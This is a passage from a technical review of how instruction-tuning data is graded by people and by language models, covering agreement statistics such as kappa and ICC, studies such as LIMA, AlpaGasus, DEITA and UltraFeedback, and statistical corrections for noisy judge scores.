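where q is the number of grades, w is the credit for each pair of grades (1 if they are identical), and πₖ is the average share of grade k.

Suppose two people grade 100 responses from 0 to 4 for coherence, and nearly all the responses are coherent. Both give 80 of them a 4 and two of them a 3. On the other 18, one person gives a 4 and the other a 3, with each person giving the higher grade nine times. Exact agreement is 82%. With quadratic penalties for disagreement, the observed weighted agreement is 0.989 for both kappa and AC2. The weighted agreement expected by chance is 0.988 under kappa's formula and 0.184 under AC2's, so kappa is 0.08 and AC2 is 0.99.

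Both figures are correct. Kappa is low because the graders rarely agree on which responses deserve a 3, and AC2 is high because they never differ by more than a point. Researchers who expect skewed grades often prefer Gwet's coefficients for this reason, as in *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025), where ratings of researchers' profiles were highly skewed. For someone who wants to find the few bad responses, though, the kappa of 0.08 is the more useful warning.

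The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the items. It can describe either one grader or the average of a panel, and the two kinds of value aren't directly comparable. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports an ICC between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single person. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 0.957 for the average of 12 people using a scale from 0 to 5, which corresponds to about 0.65 for one person by the Spearman-Brown formula.

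Even values of the same statistic aren't always comparable. Llama 2's AC2 varied by 0.18 depending only on which models were evaluated. The prevalence effect probably lowered HelpSteer2's kappa for coherence, where the average grade was 3.64 out of 4.

### What the design of a scale changes

A scale with more points allows finer distinctions, but only if graders can make them consistently. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students grade 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in random order. The panel's ICC was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, so the range made little difference. However, the students could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the shorter scales allowed distinctions as fine as the longest one. The experiment doesn't settle whether four whole grades are better than seven.

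The type of item affected agreement much more than the choice of scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, the panel figures convert to single-grader values of about 0.79 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0.43 for judging open-ended answers. These values are rough because there were only 25 items of each type, but the gap between them is far wider than any gap between the three scales.

Separate grades help when the qualities vary independently. In HelpSteer2, verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness (a correlation of 0.06), so one grade couldn't have measured both. Correctness was so closely tied to helpfulness that grading it separately added little for most responses, though it would still matter for a reply like the one about eczema. Extra grades also take time, and a grader who has already formed an overall opinion may repeat it in each grade.

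The grading setting can matter as much as the scale. HelpSteer2's graders rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, because early trials suggested that this gave better-calibrated scores. In an earlier study by Karpinska and colleagues, crowd workers were much better at telling human-written stories from machine-written ones when they saw both together.

A reference answer gives all graders the same standard. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that three people agreed best on image generation, the only task with an external target, and less well on two open-ended tasks. But a reference can also lead graders to mark down a good answer that takes another approach. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models human-written reference answers to use when choosing between two responses. With a reference, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched people's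 choices more often on questions about a supplied text (73.0%, up from 64.8%) but less often on brainstorming (62.5%, down from 65.3%), where there is rarely one right list of ideas.

Practice and screening remove some careless graders. Lyu and colleagues tested 50 candidates on ten pairs of responses that were easy to tell apart, required at least nine correct answers, and hired 16 people. Passing such a test shows that a grader is paying attention, but not that those who pass will agree on harder pairs. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, short training raised graders' confidence more than their accuracy, and the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study wanted 10 to 20 stories to get used to a scale. A useful practice round therefore needs difficult cases and an explanation of each grade.

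### One expert grading the same material twice

Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, had experts rate audio descriptions, which are spoken accounts of what is on screen for viewers who can't see it. One professional describer for German and another for Italian gave each description an overall rating of one to five stars and marked any of 24 kinds of error. The descriptions came from two AI systems and from professionals. The experts rated them in random order and didn't know the source.

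The researchers included ten groups of three consecutive descriptions from each source twice to measure each expert's consistency. Cohen's kappa for the star ratings was 0.72 for the Italian expert and 0.80 for the German one. That is good consistency, but it doesn't show whether a second expert would have given the same grades, because an expert who is always too strict or always overlooks the same fault will also have a high kappa.

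The Italian expert never gave five stars, even to professional work. On average, professional descriptions got 3.3 stars in Italian and 4.1 in German, while those from the better AI system, based on GPT-4o, got 2.0 and 2.4. With one grader per language, we can't tell whether the Italian descriptions were worse or the Italian expert was stricter. Comparisons within each language are much safer, since the same person graded all three sources.

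Consistency varied widely by type of error. Kappa was between 0.66 and 0.74 for English-influenced wording and between 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical or clumsy text, but it was 0.29 for a bad description of a character and 0.04 for a "contextual gap". Rare errors can have low kappas because of the prevalence effect, but the pattern also makes sense without it. An English phrase in an Italian sentence is visible on both readings, while whether there is a gap in the context depends on what the listener already knows.

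The experts saw short clips rather than whole films, so some of the errors they marked may have been false alarms. Italian often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and the expert marked more missing names in professional Italian descriptions. Someone following the whole film might have known who was meant. Showing graders longer clips might prevent this kind of mistake, which more careful grading wouldn't fix.

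### Ratings against paired choices

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings of two responses often disagreed with a direct choice between them, though someone who gives response A a 5 and response B a 4 should also prefer A. They turned each pair of 1-to-7 ratings of Alpaca responses into a preference, or a tie if the ratings were equal, and compared it with a direct choice of A, B or "equal". The two disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs judged by people and on 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5.

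These figures include every case in which one method gave a tie and the other a preference, so the 58% overstates how often ratings and choices favored different responses. Ties were likely because people gave many responses the top grade of 7. People also disagree when the method stays the same. When four people chose between responses, the fourth matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side said "equal".

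In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a study of 720 pairs, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 graduate students in computer science and trained them for an hour. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Each student rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, choosing the better one and saying how much better it was. Two students judged each item.

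A student's ratings and choices gave the same result for 60% of pairs. For another 28%, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The two methods contradicted each other on the remaining pairs, about 12%. Most inconsistencies were small differences that appeared with only one method. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that inconsistent pairs tended to be closer in quality.

Whether graders rate responses or choose between them can still change a conclusion. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict GPT-3.5's ratings and another to predict its choices, then used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people evaluated the results by choosing between responses, the model trained on choices improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4 points for the model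 trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. One possible reason is that the human graders gave higher ratings to denser responses but put more weight on accuracy when comparing two.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that people agree better on paired choices than on ratings, although paired choices are popular partly because researchers expect better agreement. Quadratic weighted kappa between students was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. When Dsouza and Kovatchev reduced both to a simple preference, kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for choices.

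Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked at which items the graders seriously disagreed on, meaning their scores differed by at least three points. These items overlapped by 25% between the two tasks. The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous regardless of the task. That may be right, but chance alone would produce an overlap of roughly 11% to 15%, and two graders are too few to show whether an item is ambiguous or one of them made a mistake. If many of the disagreements came from mistakes, the overlap would be small even if some items were ambiguous in both tasks.

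They also suggest that leaving out the seriously disputed items gives a high-quality dataset, because kappa then rises from 0.48 to 0.70. But the same rule raised kappa from 0 to 0.50 for two graders rating at random, so the higher kappa is weak evidence of quality.

Agreement on choices also depends on what people are judging. Lyu and colleagues collected four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs of responses, covering 11 kinds of task. They measured how often one person matched the majority of the other three. The table compares this rate with the rates for a random choice and for a rule that always picks the shorter response.

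| Task | One person | Random choice | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 59.5% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% | 46.3% | 43.8% |
| Summarising | 63.4% | 50.1% | 56.6% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 71.9% | 41.1% | 65.6% |
| Extracting information | 73.8% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Reasoning about numbers | 74.3% | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| All 11 tasks | 67.0% | 48.2% | 53.2% |

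People agreed more when the answer was easy to check. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and correcting them would widen the gap. A person beat a random choice by 10 points on general questions and by about 31 on questions about a supplied text. Each task had only about 160 pairs on average, so differences of a few points between tasks mean little.

The low figure for general questions is surprising, because many of them have factual answers, such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?" On these questions, always picking the shorter response predicted the majority's choice slightly better than another person's choice did. Perhaps both responses were often correct, so the graders chose on length and detail. If so, their disagreement is weak evidence of how well people can recognise a wrong answer.

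### Disagreement as error or as information

On one view, disagreement is error that researchers should reduce. This view is most convincing for factual questions. If two graders pass a response with a wrong date and a third looks the date up and fails it, they disagree because only one of them checked, not because reasonable people could differ. Recording the response as "67% acceptable" would make no sense. Training graders, clarifying the criteria and having someone settle disputed cases (adjudication) can all make the grades more accurate.

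A reward model, which predicts how people would grade a response, scored 88.8% on a standard test after training on HelpSteer2. The same base model scored 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had more responses but only one grader for each. More careful grading can't explain the whole improvement, because HelpSteer2 also had better and more varied responses. But the dataset was evidently still useful for training after its strict selection.

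The other view is that some disagreement is informative. The computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that reducing everyone's labels to one answer throws away legitimate differences of judgement. Suppose five people grade a joke 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and a dull but harmless answer 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Both average 2.4, although most people loved the joke and the rest disliked it, while everyone was lukewarm about the other answer. The average hides this difference, which matters when deciding what a model should learn.

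Researchers can keep that difference by training a model grader on the whole distribution. If qₖ is the share of people who gave grade k and pₖ is the probability the model assigns to it, training minimises

L = −Σ qₖ log pₖ,

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the people's shares. For the joke, the ideal prediction is 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 0, with nothing for the average grade that nobody gave.

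Later work applies the idea to preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev report that Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that combining everyone's preferences favours the majority and ignores minorities. They also report that Poddar and colleagues trained models to distinguish users with different preferences and improved on existing methods by 10% to 25%. Wang, Dong and colleagues dropped the most disputed items from HelpSteer2, which risks removing the responses on which groups differ. The team knew this, and tolerated gaps of up to two points partly because some differences are matters of taste.

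Estimating a distribution of ratings takes more graders than most projects can afford. If people are evenly split on whether a response is acceptable, three graders will be unanimous a quarter of the time. The distribution also includes graders' mistakes and misunderstandings along with real differences of opinion.

Repeated grading helps to separate them. Li and colleagues model the grade that person j gives to item i as

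Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, αᵢ the quality of the item and βⱼ the person's leniency. Everything else goes into εᵢⱼ, including both a moment's inattention and a lasting dislike of puns. If people grade the same items again some weeks later, inattention will usually produce a different grade and the dislike of puns the same one. Suppose the variance of ε is 0.8, and comparing people's first and second grades shows that 0.3 of it comes from changes of mind. The remaining 0.5 is stable, and no amount of extra care will remove it.

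Graders also differ consistently in how lenient they are, and the differences can be large. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated models' analyses of company reports. Both Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC indicated that the ratings varied more between experts than between analyses.

A stable difference may still be an error, since someone who has misread the criteria will misread them again next month. Written reasons can expose such errors. The German expert in the audio-description study gave one star to descriptions from one film and explained that they were decent translations of foreign dialogue included in the professional script, not audio descriptions. Rios and colleagues removed all 32. Without the explanation, these grades would have counted as evidence of poor professional work, and a second reading would have confirmed them.

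Asking graders for brief reasons can work on a larger scale. HelpSteer2's graders could tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing information and a false premise in the instruction, and say how confident they were about correctness. If one grader gives a 4 and another gives a 1 and ticks "incorrect information", somebody can check the facts. When both accept the facts but disagree about whether the answer is too long, there may be no error to correct, and it makes more sense to keep both grades.

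Graders' reasons are limited as evidence, because people don't always know why they prefer something. In *Llama 2*, graders often favoured one of two correct answers to a factual question because of its style, which the researchers discovered only by reading the examples. For VariErr NLI, Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked graders to judge one another's reasons. This is a stronger test, because a grade that other graders also find reasonable probably reflects a real difference of judgement.

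## Handing the grading to models, 2023 to 2026

Correcting examples by hand, as experts did for *CoachLM*, is too slow for a dataset of 50,000 or more. To get around this, researchers in 2023 tried both training on far fewer, carefully chosen examples and having a model do the grading.

### A thousand examples chosen by hand

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, all written by people. They hypothesized that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and that instruction tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to answer in. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

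The researchers wrote 200 of the examples and lightly edited 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. The other 750 came from public websites. For the 400 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, the researchers used users' votes as quality grades. They took the top answer to a popular question if its score was at least 10, then dropped answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person. Votes were not useful on Reddit, where a witty or sarcastic reply often gets more votes than a serious one, so the researchers picked 150 Reddit stories and poems by hand.

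Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% against text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

That last result strengthened the case for quality over quantity, but accuracy was only one of the differences between the two datasets. LIMA's outputs also share a consistent tone and average about 685 tokens, far more than Alpaca's. In a more controlled test, Zhou and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger brought no further gain. But the filters selected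 for length and style as well as votes, so the half point can't be attributed to accuracy alone.

The study also gave researchers a reason to trust models as graders. On 50 pairs of responses, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% to 79% of the time, and people agreed with one another 78% to 82% of the time. Agreement counted as half a point when only one of two graders called a tie, so graders choosing at random between the first response, the second response and a tie would score about 56%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that choosing and writing training examples like the study's takes much mental effort and is hard to scale up.

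### How ChatGPT filtered Alpaca

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT instead of people to grade training examples. They gave it the instruction, input and output of each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples and asked it to rate the output's accuracy from 0 to 5, with the score on the first line and an explanation below. They kept every example that scored 4.5 or more, which left 9,229, just under 18%. They then trained LLaMA on those examples with the same settings used for Alpaca.

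The 82% of Alpaca that was filtered out was not all inaccurate. Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples. ChatGPT graded in half-point steps, so some 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, must have scored exactly 4.0. Both of the published Alpaca examples with that score lost marks for lack of detail. One is a sound paragraph on how economists use statistics, which ChatGPT rated as fairly accurate but marked down for leaving out specific methods. Although the prompt told ChatGPT to grade accuracy, the grades partly measured how detailed the answers were.

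Some of the published grades are wrong. For an instruction to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, the output is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave this a 2, explaining that the output had classified the banana as an animal, but the output, though clumsy, classifies it as a vegetable. Two requests for a design, one for a logo and one for a poster, have no real output. They scored 2 and 2.5, although a missing answer would seem to deserve 0. Putting the score before the explanation may have made such mistakes more likely, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation that follows the score can only justify it.

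### Results against the full set and a random sample

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on 730 instructions from four collections, including the 252 from Self-Instruct. GPT-4 scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 10, then scored them again in reverse order, because model judges tend to favour a response for its position. A model was credited with a win only if it won both times, or won once and drew once.

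The model trained on the filtered 9,000 examples beat the one trained on all 52,000 on each of the four collections, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 picked at random. Training on about 6,000 of the filtered examples was enough to match training on the full set.

The looser threshold helped much less. The 39,000-example model beat the full-set model on two collections and showed no advantage on the other two. This fits poorly with the idea that filtering works by removing wrong answers, because the 13,000 or so examples dropped at this threshold, all with scores below 4.0, should include the worst errors. Most of the benefit came from also dropping the 30,000 examples with a score of 4.0, many of which may have been correct but brief.

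Benchmarks with fixed answers gave more mixed results. The table shows scores on difficult problems (BIG-bench Hard), reading comprehension with arithmetic (DROP), programming (HumanEval) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| | BIG-bench Hard | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random 9,000 | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B, filtered 9,000 | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
| 7B, all 52,000 | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
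| 13B, random 9,000 | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| 13B, filtered 9,000 | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, all 52,000 | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

Training on the filtered data gave higher scores than training on the random sample in every comparison, though often only slightly. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each gap there amounts to one problem. Compared with the full set, the filtered data gave slightly higher scores on three benchmarks and a score about two points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with some 14,000 questions, where chance matters much less. The discarded examples therefore helped somewhat with general knowledge.

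Filtering also changed the mix of subjects. The filter kept 85 of the 718 examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, or 12%, compared with 18% of all examples. Chen and colleagues say this is why the 7-billion-parameter model had no advantage in code generation on one of the four collections. Their explanation is plausible, but keeping 18% of these examples would have added only about 40, and the HumanEval scores show no loss. Even so, a single threshold can unintentionally cut one subject more than another.

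### The same model family as grader and judge

Chen and colleagues cite cost as one reason for not using human graders. The other is that people find it hard to detect the eloquent but incorrect answers that strong models write. Clark and colleagues' participants often judged texts by their form, which suggests that this worry is reasonable. But ChatGPT may not detect such answers any better, and *AlpaGasus* does not compare ChatGPT's grades with known errors. In Iskander and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT's simple verdicts often differed from people's.

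The grading was also not independent, because OpenAI's models wrote the Alpaca data, chose the best of it and judged most of the results. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 are both biased toward a certain kind of answer, ChatGPT will select examples of it, the trained model will imitate them, and GPT-4 will give that model's answers higher scores, whether or not they are more accurate.

A human study partly answers this. Three people compared the filtered and full-set models at 13 billion parameters on 160 prompts, 40 from each collection, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur about three times in 1,000, so GPT-4's preference for the filtered model was evidently not just a quirk of OpenAI's models.

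However, the study did not include the model trained on 9,000 random examples, so it can't show whether people preferred the filtered model because ChatGPT chose its examples or simply because it was trained on fewer. The graders were also told to consider completeness along with accuracy, relevance and coherence, so they may have liked fuller answers for the same reason ChatGPT did. If people miss fluent errors in training data, they will also miss them in a trained model's responses.

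Another experiment in *AlpaGasus* addresses the shared-taste problem by changing the grader. Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 grade the examples instead of ChatGPT. Training on the 8,000 examples it graded highest beat training on the full set on three of the four collections, and also beat training on 8,000 random examples. Because a different company's model chose the examples, the benefit can't depend entirely on ChatGPT and GPT-4 having similar preferences. Both companies' models could still score detailed answers higher, but filtered data also beat random data on the fixed-answer benchmarks, where no model's preferences affect the score. Together these results make a fair case that the grades carry useful information, though they don't show that the information is mainly about accuracy.

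### Adding complexity and diversity

In December 2023, a second group ran a similar filter on other data and got the opposite result. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing 6,000 training examples from two pools. The stronger pool had 300,000 examples from datasets used to train the best open models of the time, and the weaker one had 100,000, about half of them from Alpaca. The group trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each selection and tested it on MT-Bench, 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10.

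| Basis of selection | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's direct accuracy scores, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| New quality score, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| New quality score, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| New complexity score, whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Choosing examples by direct scores, the method of *AlpaGasus*, did worse than choosing at random from either pool. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave most examples similar and very high scores, which alone would make the selection close to random, not worse. It may have done worse because short answers to simple questions earn full marks for accuracy most easily. The three Alpaca examples that *AlpaGasus* prints with a score of 5 all have one-line outputs, such as "Good luck" as the translation of "Bonne chance". Choosing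 from the top of the scale may therefore select many such examples, which teach a model little about hard questions.

To get more varied grades, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare versions of the same example. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT improve each response five times, which gave six versions. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six in a single prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to predict these scores so that it could grade a whole pool cheaply. They built a complexity grader in the same way, using five successively harder versions of each instruction.

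One example from Liu and colleagues suggests that their quality score measures description and praise more than accuracy. The instruction is to find the title of a book about a political movement. Four versions of the response name what appears to be the same book, each adding more description and praise. Direct scoring gave all four 4.5, while ranking gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement because the new scores distinguish the versions. But if accuracy is the criterion, responses that name the same book should get about the same grade. The ranking doesn't check whether the book exists, and the score keeps rising even though part of the title disappears halfway through the series.

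The new score therefore rewards fuller answers, as the table also suggests. In the weaker pool, choosing the longest responses scored 5.65, almost the same as the trained grader's 5.67. The grader had a clearer lead in the stronger pool, where length helped less.

The final method, DEITA, multiplies each example's quality score by its complexity score and sorts the pool by the result. It then goes down the list and skips any example too similar to one already chosen, as measured by LLaMA's internal representation of the text. It does this because a grader that marks examples one at a time can give top marks to many near-copies.

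The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 6.46 on MT-Bench when trained on 6,000 examples chosen this way from the stronger pool, compared with 5.84 for a random choice. Training on about 3,000 chosen examples worked as well as training on the whole pool of 300,000. As the selection grew, performance rose and then declined, which suggests the lower-ranked examples did some harm.

On the same test, MT-Bench, the model scored only 4.29 when trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples, well below its score when trained on 6,000 random examples from the stronger pool. This may be partly because MT-Bench includes a follow-up to every question, while LIMA's examples are all single exchanges. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their own model, which failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten conversations. Adding 30 longer conversations to the training data largely fixed this.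 A small dataset can work well, but the model is likely to be weak at any kind of task the dataset leaves out.

Liu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation. They first tried Mechanical Turk, but found the workers' answers inconsistent and turned to four fellow researchers who did not know which model had written which response. On 100 prompts, the model trained on DEITA's selection of data won 34 comparisons against one trained on a random selection, tied 43 and lost 23. Liu and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but a split of 34 to 23 could easily be due to chance. The human evidence for DEITA is weaker than that for AlpaGasus, although DEITA was at least compared with the right baseline, a random selection.

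### Top scores for bad responses in UltraFeedback

A model's grades can also be wrong without any misjudgement. UltraFeedback contains model responses to about 64,000 prompts, with scores and written critiques by GPT-4. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes it as a widely used open dataset for training on preferences. A popular version used GPT-4's overall score to mark one response to each prompt as "chosen".

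In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes software for labelling data, sorted the chosen responses by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. Many were bad. GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative, but the accompanying scores were very high, usually 10. The staff found hundreds of such cases, narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the dataset's creators.

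A harsh critique beside a perfect score looks more like an error in recording or processing the grades than a mistake in judging the responses. The error is particularly harmful for filtering, because any score threshold would keep these examples. It would also have been much harder to find if GPT-4 had given only scores.

Argilla's staff avoided the faulty scores by averaging GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. This changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. Two thousand faulty examples can't account for so many changes, so the overall scores and the averaged ratings must often have ranked different responses highest even where the scores weren't faulty. Argilla used the new choices to train a model called Notus, which came out on 1 December 2023, according to its page on Ollama, a library of open models. In a test with a model as judge,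 Notus did better than Zephyr, an earlier model trained by the same method on the original scores. That result doesn't show how much harm the faulty scores did, because the switch to averaged ratings also changed many sound labels. Argilla left open which kind of score would work better once the fault was fixed.

### Small graders for a billion examples

By 2026, models much smaller than ChatGPT were grading far larger datasets. *FineInstructions* produced about 1.08 billion pairs of instructions and answers from one collection of web documents. Flow Judge, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, graded each pair from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5 (answers the request without extraneous, vague or repetitive content). The researchers kept pairs graded 4 or above.

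Accuracy is not part of the definition of either the highest or the lowest grade on this scale. The procedure relies on the source document for accuracy, since at least 80% of each answer must be copied from it. This limits how much the model can invent, but it also carries over the document's errors. One published answer about the effects of diabetes comes from a mailing-list message and keeps its misspelling of "accompanied". The top grade also rules out extraneous content, whereas DEITA's quality score tends to rise with response length, so a wordy answer could pass DEITA's filter and fail this one.

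The researchers trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered pairs from two collections of documents. MixEval has questions with reference answers, and MT-Bench-101 has open-ended requests, for which a model grades the responses out of 10.

| | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens, unfiltered | 30.1 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
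| 23 billion tokens, filtered | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| 300 billion tokens, unfiltered | 33.3 | 21.8 | 3.6 |
| 300 billion tokens, filtered | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 |

Filtering raised both grades for open-ended responses but made no consistent difference on questions with reference answers. The one-point drop on the hard set amounts to only ten of its 1,000 questions. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, another set of open-ended requests judged by a model, the filtered version won 61.4% of the time with the larger collection but only 46.5% with the smaller one. *FineInstructions* calls this an overall improvement, which is fair for the larger collection but too favorable for the smaller one.

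The pattern resembles that of AlpaGasus, where filtering slightly reduced the model's general knowledge and helped most when a judge compared whole responses. We would expect this if high grades mainly go to answers that are relevant and well put together. Here the grader and the judges come from different companies, so a bias specific to one model family is a less likely explanation than it was in 2023.

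## Treating quality scores as noisy labels, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 projects mostly used model graders' scores without correcting them. From 2024, researchers tried to estimate how often such scores were wrong and to correct them before choosing training data. How well that works depends on whether the errors are random or favour a certain type of answer.

### Random errors in audits, filters and comparisons

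Suppose 54% of the examples in a pool are valid, and a grader passes 90% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones. Let θ be the share of valid examples, s the share of valid examples that pass and f the share of invalid examples that pass. The grader then passes

P = θs + (1 − θ)f = 0.54 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 0.25 = 60.1%

of the pool. An audit that takes this as the share of valid examples overstates quality by six points. The bias can also go the other way, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A grader overstates quality when θ is below f / (1 − s + f), which is 71.4% here, and understates it above that point. In a pool with 90% valid examples, this grader would pass only 83.5%.

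For a filter, what matters is the share of valid examples among those that pass:

θs / P = 0.486 / 0.601 = 80.9%.

From a pool of 100,000 examples, the filter keeps 60,100, of which 11,500 are invalid, and discards 5,400 valid ones. About 81% of the kept examples are valid, up from 54% in the original pool. Filtering multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid examples by s/f, the share of valid examples kept divided by the share of invalid examples kept, which is 3.6 here. A grader that rarely passes invalid examples can therefore be useful even if it rejects many valid ones.

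The pass rate can be written as P = f + (s − f)θ, where θ is the share of valid examples and s and f are the rates at which the grader passes valid and invalid ones. If s and f are the same for two pools, the true gap between them is multiplied by s − f, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes valid and invalid examples equally often. If a second pool has 64% valid examples, the grader passes 66.6% of it, and its J of 0.65 makes a true gap of 10 points appear as 6.5. The better pool still has the higher pass rate as long as s is larger than f, but detecting the difference takes roughly 2.4 times as many graded examples as with a perfect grader.

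If s and f are known, the same equation gives the true share:

θ = (P − f) / (s − f).

This is a 1978 correction from epidemiology, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the invented pool it gives (0.601 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 54%, the correct value. In practice, people have to grade a sample to estimate s and f, and Lee and colleagues give confidence intervals that include the uncertainty this adds. If people find 100 valid and 100 invalid examples for this purpose, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7.7 points by their variance formula, even if the model grades an unlimited number of other examples. If people instead graded 200 random examples without the model, the margin would be 6.9 points. For a grader of this quality, the correction therefore saves work only if the same values of s and f can be reused on other datasets.

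### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Graders often have different error rates for different kinds of answer. Suppose the grader above passes 25% of invalid short answers but 40% of invalid long ones. If 54% of a pool of short answers and 50% of a pool of long answers are valid, the grader passes 60.1% of the short answers and 65% of the long ones, so the long pool appears almost five points better even though fewer of its answers are valid.

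Averaging repeated gradings of the same answer does not remove graders' leniency toward long answers, because the gradings share it. Grading more long answers doesn't help either, because most of them are scored too high. A filter based on these scores keeps too many long answers, which the trained model will then imitate. Errors tied to topic can likewise remove much of one subject from the training set, and errors tied to style can fill it with one way of writing.

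*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of a reversed comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the key. When Mistral Large graded the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points less accurate, which excluded the true difference. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so a correct answer from Gemma was barely more likely to pass than a wrong one. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the ranking.

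When Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models, the estimated gap grew from 12.7 to 33 points in the wrong direction, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ starts with the human grades of a sample and adjusts them by the difference between the grader's pass rate on the full set and its pass rate on that sample. If the grader is poor, the adjustment gets little weight. This method did better, correctly putting Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true lead. It also needs new human grades for each model, which the older correction was attractive for avoiding.

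Length is a likely cause of such errors, but graders differ in how they treat it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three model graders preferred answers with added padding, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference, while Claude slightly marked padding down (−0.12). All four usually rated a complete answer above a cut-off one, so the three that preferred padding were not judging by length alone. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) reports that padding had little effect on scores when graders had a detailed rubric. Its training experiment also shows why bias matters for filtering. A model trained on 50 high-scoring answers with deliberately added biases improved less than one trained on clean answers. The difference nearly disappeared when the 50 answers were mixed with 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples.

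### How DS2 estimates errors without human grades

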